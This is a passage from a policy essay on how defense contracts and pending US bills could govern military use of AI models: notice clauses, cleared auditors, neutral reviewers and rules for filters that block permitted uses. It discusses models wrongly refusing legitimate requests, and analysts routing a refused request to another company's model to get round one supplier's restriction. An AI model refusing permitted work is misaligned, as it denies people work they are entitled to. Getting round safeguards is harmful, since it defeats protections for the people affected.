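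> *Illustration:* When the Department approves a new use of the System, it shall notify the Supplier's cleared representative ten days before the use begins and consider the representative's written comments. The Supplier may not veto the use. If a commander certifies that waiting would endanger lives, the use may begin at once. The Department shall then give notice within 72 hours and stop the use after 30 days unless an independent reviewer finds that this contract allows it.

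This gives the supplier less power than the phone calls Michael complained about, because it could not say no. The Department may still dislike it, since ten days is a long time in a war and the notice means one more person knows the plan.

The supplier also has to be willing to risk commenting. The D.C. Circuit treated a dispute about one use of Claude as a factor in favor of excluding Anthropic. The parties could agree that good-faith comments are not evidence of a supply chain risk, but it is doubtful that a contracting officer can waive a power that Congress gave the Secretary, so Congress probably has to provide that protection.

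### Auditors and a neutral with a clearance

The Department may well end up holding most of the evidence a supplier would need. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues from the buyer's side that the state should own logs of the prompts, the model version, the rules a request triggered and every human intervention. The Senate's draft defense bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

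New reporting proposals mostly send information to the Department. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill covering companies whose AI deals with the Department are worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights and how their models have evaded safeguards. They would also have to confirm the information at least every 90 days and report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours. These are reasonable demands for a company whose product runs on military networks. But if a supplier can report a theft within 72 hours, the Department could report a suspected breach of a use restriction about as quickly.

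An agency has good reason not to give its prompts to a supplier, because a foreign spy who obtained them could see what it was working on. Auditors with security clearances could instead read a sample and tell the supplier, in one unclassified line, whether they had found a breach of a particular clause. The supplier would learn almost nothing about operations but would know whether it had a dispute. An agency that wanted to hide something could use a copy of the model that the auditors didn't know about, so the auditors would also need a list of every place where the model runs.

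A neutral reviewer could then settle the dispute while the program was still running. Large international construction projects often have a standing board to decide disputes, and its decisions bind both sides until an arbitrator changes them. Secrecy makes such review harder but not impossible. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances when the government asks for a novel reading of surveillance law. These lawyers only advise the judges. In Britain, the Defence Reform Act 2014 created an independent office that could decide some pricing disputes over defense contracts awarded without competition.

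None of these bodies decides what a military customer may do with a product. The ombudsman proposed in the House's current defense bill would not either. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the ombudsman would only consult on intellectual property disputes between the Department and its contractors, and only if they wanted it.

The Department would object to an outsider halting an operation. The parties could compromise by letting the reviewer decide only what the restriction means. If the reviewer found a breach, the Secretary could continue the use by signing an override and sending it to the congressional armed services committees. The restriction would be weaker than a real ban, but a named official would have to answer for breaking it. Since the reviewer would need a clearance from the Department, the parties should name substitutes at the start.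 They could also agree that if the Department withdrew the clearance during a dispute, the use would stop until a substitute took over.

### When a safeguard blocks a permitted use

If a supplier's filter blocks something the contract permits, the analyst gets no answer in the short run. The contract has to settle whether the supplier must then remove the block. OpenAI's published terms leave this open, though Tillipman thinks Hegseth's January memo suggests the Department would say it must.

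Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the Department's request. Axios quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who objected that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

The terms should treat mistaken blocks differently from disputed ones. For example, a filter may block a request for help planning a hospital evacuation because the request mentions casualties. Neither side wants that, so the supplier should have to fix it by a deadline. But if the filter is enforcing a restriction that the Department reads differently, the block should stay until someone neutral has ruled, because lifting it sooner would remove the supplier's only protection that works at the moment of use.

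But if the supplier adds a filter that blocks a use it never negotiated to prohibit, the contract's permission should prevail. Otherwise, the supplier could change the contract's terms with a software update, and the Department would be right to refuse such a deal.

> *Illustration:* The Supplier's safeguards may block only uses that Section 4 forbids. If the parties disagree about a block, it stays in place until the Reviewer rules. The Reviewer shall rule within 48 hours. If Section 4 does not forbid the use, the Supplier shall remove the block within 24 hours.

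The 24-hour limit assumes the block is a filter. Removing a refusal the model learned in training may require a new version of the model, so the Department should test for such refusals before it accepts delivery. Wei and Shu also want to let the buyer stay on a version it has tested, because an update can change which requests a model will carry out.

Congress has said little about whether officials may order a supplier to change a model. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), section 6603 of the 2026 defense act provides that nothing in that section authorizes intelligence officials to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The provision doesn't forbid such an order, and a refusal to profile people may not count as a viewpoint.

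### Failure in the middle of an operation

The military's best objection to supplier control is that a tool might stop working while people depend on it. If a model is helping to send helicopters to wounded soldiers and a filter misreads the request, a ruling within 48 hours comes too late. Wei and Shu add that a supplier can gain influence without withdrawing its service. Once a military has built its work around one model, the possibility of withdrawal is enough to change the bargaining.

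Suppliers can reduce this worry by asking for narrower rights. A contract could let the supplier suspend one kind of use or one group of accounts after giving notice, but not interrupt a task already under way. Microsoft did something like this when it disabled only some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions. Termination is much cruder because, as Tillipman points out, it withdraws the technology entirely and only after the disputed use has happened.

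Another answer is to let a commander go ahead in an emergency and explain afterward, as in the notice clause above. The danger is that the emergency never ends. Until 2006, the National Security Agency collected phone records under short-term authorizations that the president kept renewing. The sample clause therefore requires the Department to stop after 30 days unless someone outside the Department agrees that the contract allows the use.

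Wei and Shu propose making the model replaceable. The military would own the software that assigns tasks, applies constraints, keeps logs and controls final approval. If a supplier refused a task or withdrew, the military could switch to another model or to a simpler fallback. The design is conceptual and they report no test of it, but US policy is moving in this direction. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the Department to revise its purchasing so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Field reports that the Senate's defense bill would require competition between AI suppliers and prevent the Department from being locked in to one. According to Vincent, the Department had already signed agreements in May with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to use their technology on classified networks "for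 lawful operational use".

A department with several models has less reason to fear any one supplier's filter and less reason to respect it. If one model refuses to profile Americans, an analyst can send the request to another company's model. Wei and Shu would go further and put the refusal rules under state control. Having replaceable models answers the military's objection, but it also means that a single supplier's restriction does very little for the people it was supposed to protect. Those people need a rule that binds the Department whichever model it uses.

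### The case for Congress

Tillipman argues that neither the supplier nor the Department should settle these questions by contract. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and they lack the "democratic accountability, public deliberation, and institutional durability" of statutes. This objection applies to both sides, since voters did not choose Amodei and can't read most of the terms that the Department negotiates.

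Contract terms are also easy to drop. A company may give one up to win business, and a new Secretary may refuse to renew it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar weakness in promises between states, which may lose credibility because the people in government change.

Congress can also set terms that a supplier could hardly win in a negotiation. It can limit the use of every company's model at once, make some violations crimes, protect suppliers that ask questions, and give a reviewer the legal right to see secret records.

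The executive branch would still read the statute first, though. The word "relevant" in Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not stop the government from collecting nearly everyone's phone records. So Congress would need to be just as careful about definitions, written reasons and outside review as the parties to a contract. It may also be unwilling to act. *On AI Red Lines*, which calls for new legislation, said in early 2026 that Republicans did not want to limit a Republican administration.

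### The bills so far

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, it would bar the Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". A bill Gillibrand introduced in June would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions", MeriTalk reports. The same article describes another bill that would protect personnel who report misuse of AI, which might reveal some secret uses. That bill's limits would also apply when the Department helps other agencies, so the Department could not avoid them by doing the same work for immigration officials, for example.

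On June 8, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the proposal that has got furthest. Coons' office wrote in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) that the bill followed attempts by the Department to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies that required safeguards. The sponsors' summary, *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), lists a ban on using the military's AI for "mass surveillance of persons inside the United States". Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The Department would probably decide when a system had reached that threshold.

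The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this bill into its draft of the annual defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as banning the use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Those verbs are better than "mass surveillance" because a log can show that someone built a profile. But a flat ban on tracking would stop the Department from using AI to follow a known spy, so the text presumably has exceptions. The Arms Control Association found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The AI section of the committee's summary mentions "prohibited uses" but lists no protection for a supplier that insists on its own restrictions.

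The House version leaves the Pentagon more discretion. It would have the department write or revise its own guidelines for AI that supports targeting and planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An amendment that responded directly to the Anthropic dispute failed in a House committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

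The defense bill has moved slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. In July, Senate Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved one in the Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The two chambers also have to agree on a single text, so the AI provisions may change or disappear.

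The wording could decide the location-data case. The agency would need a separate legal basis for profiling each of several million people under Slotkin's bill, and it has none. But it could argue again that purchased data is not surveillance if the restriction only banned "mass surveillance of persons inside the United States".
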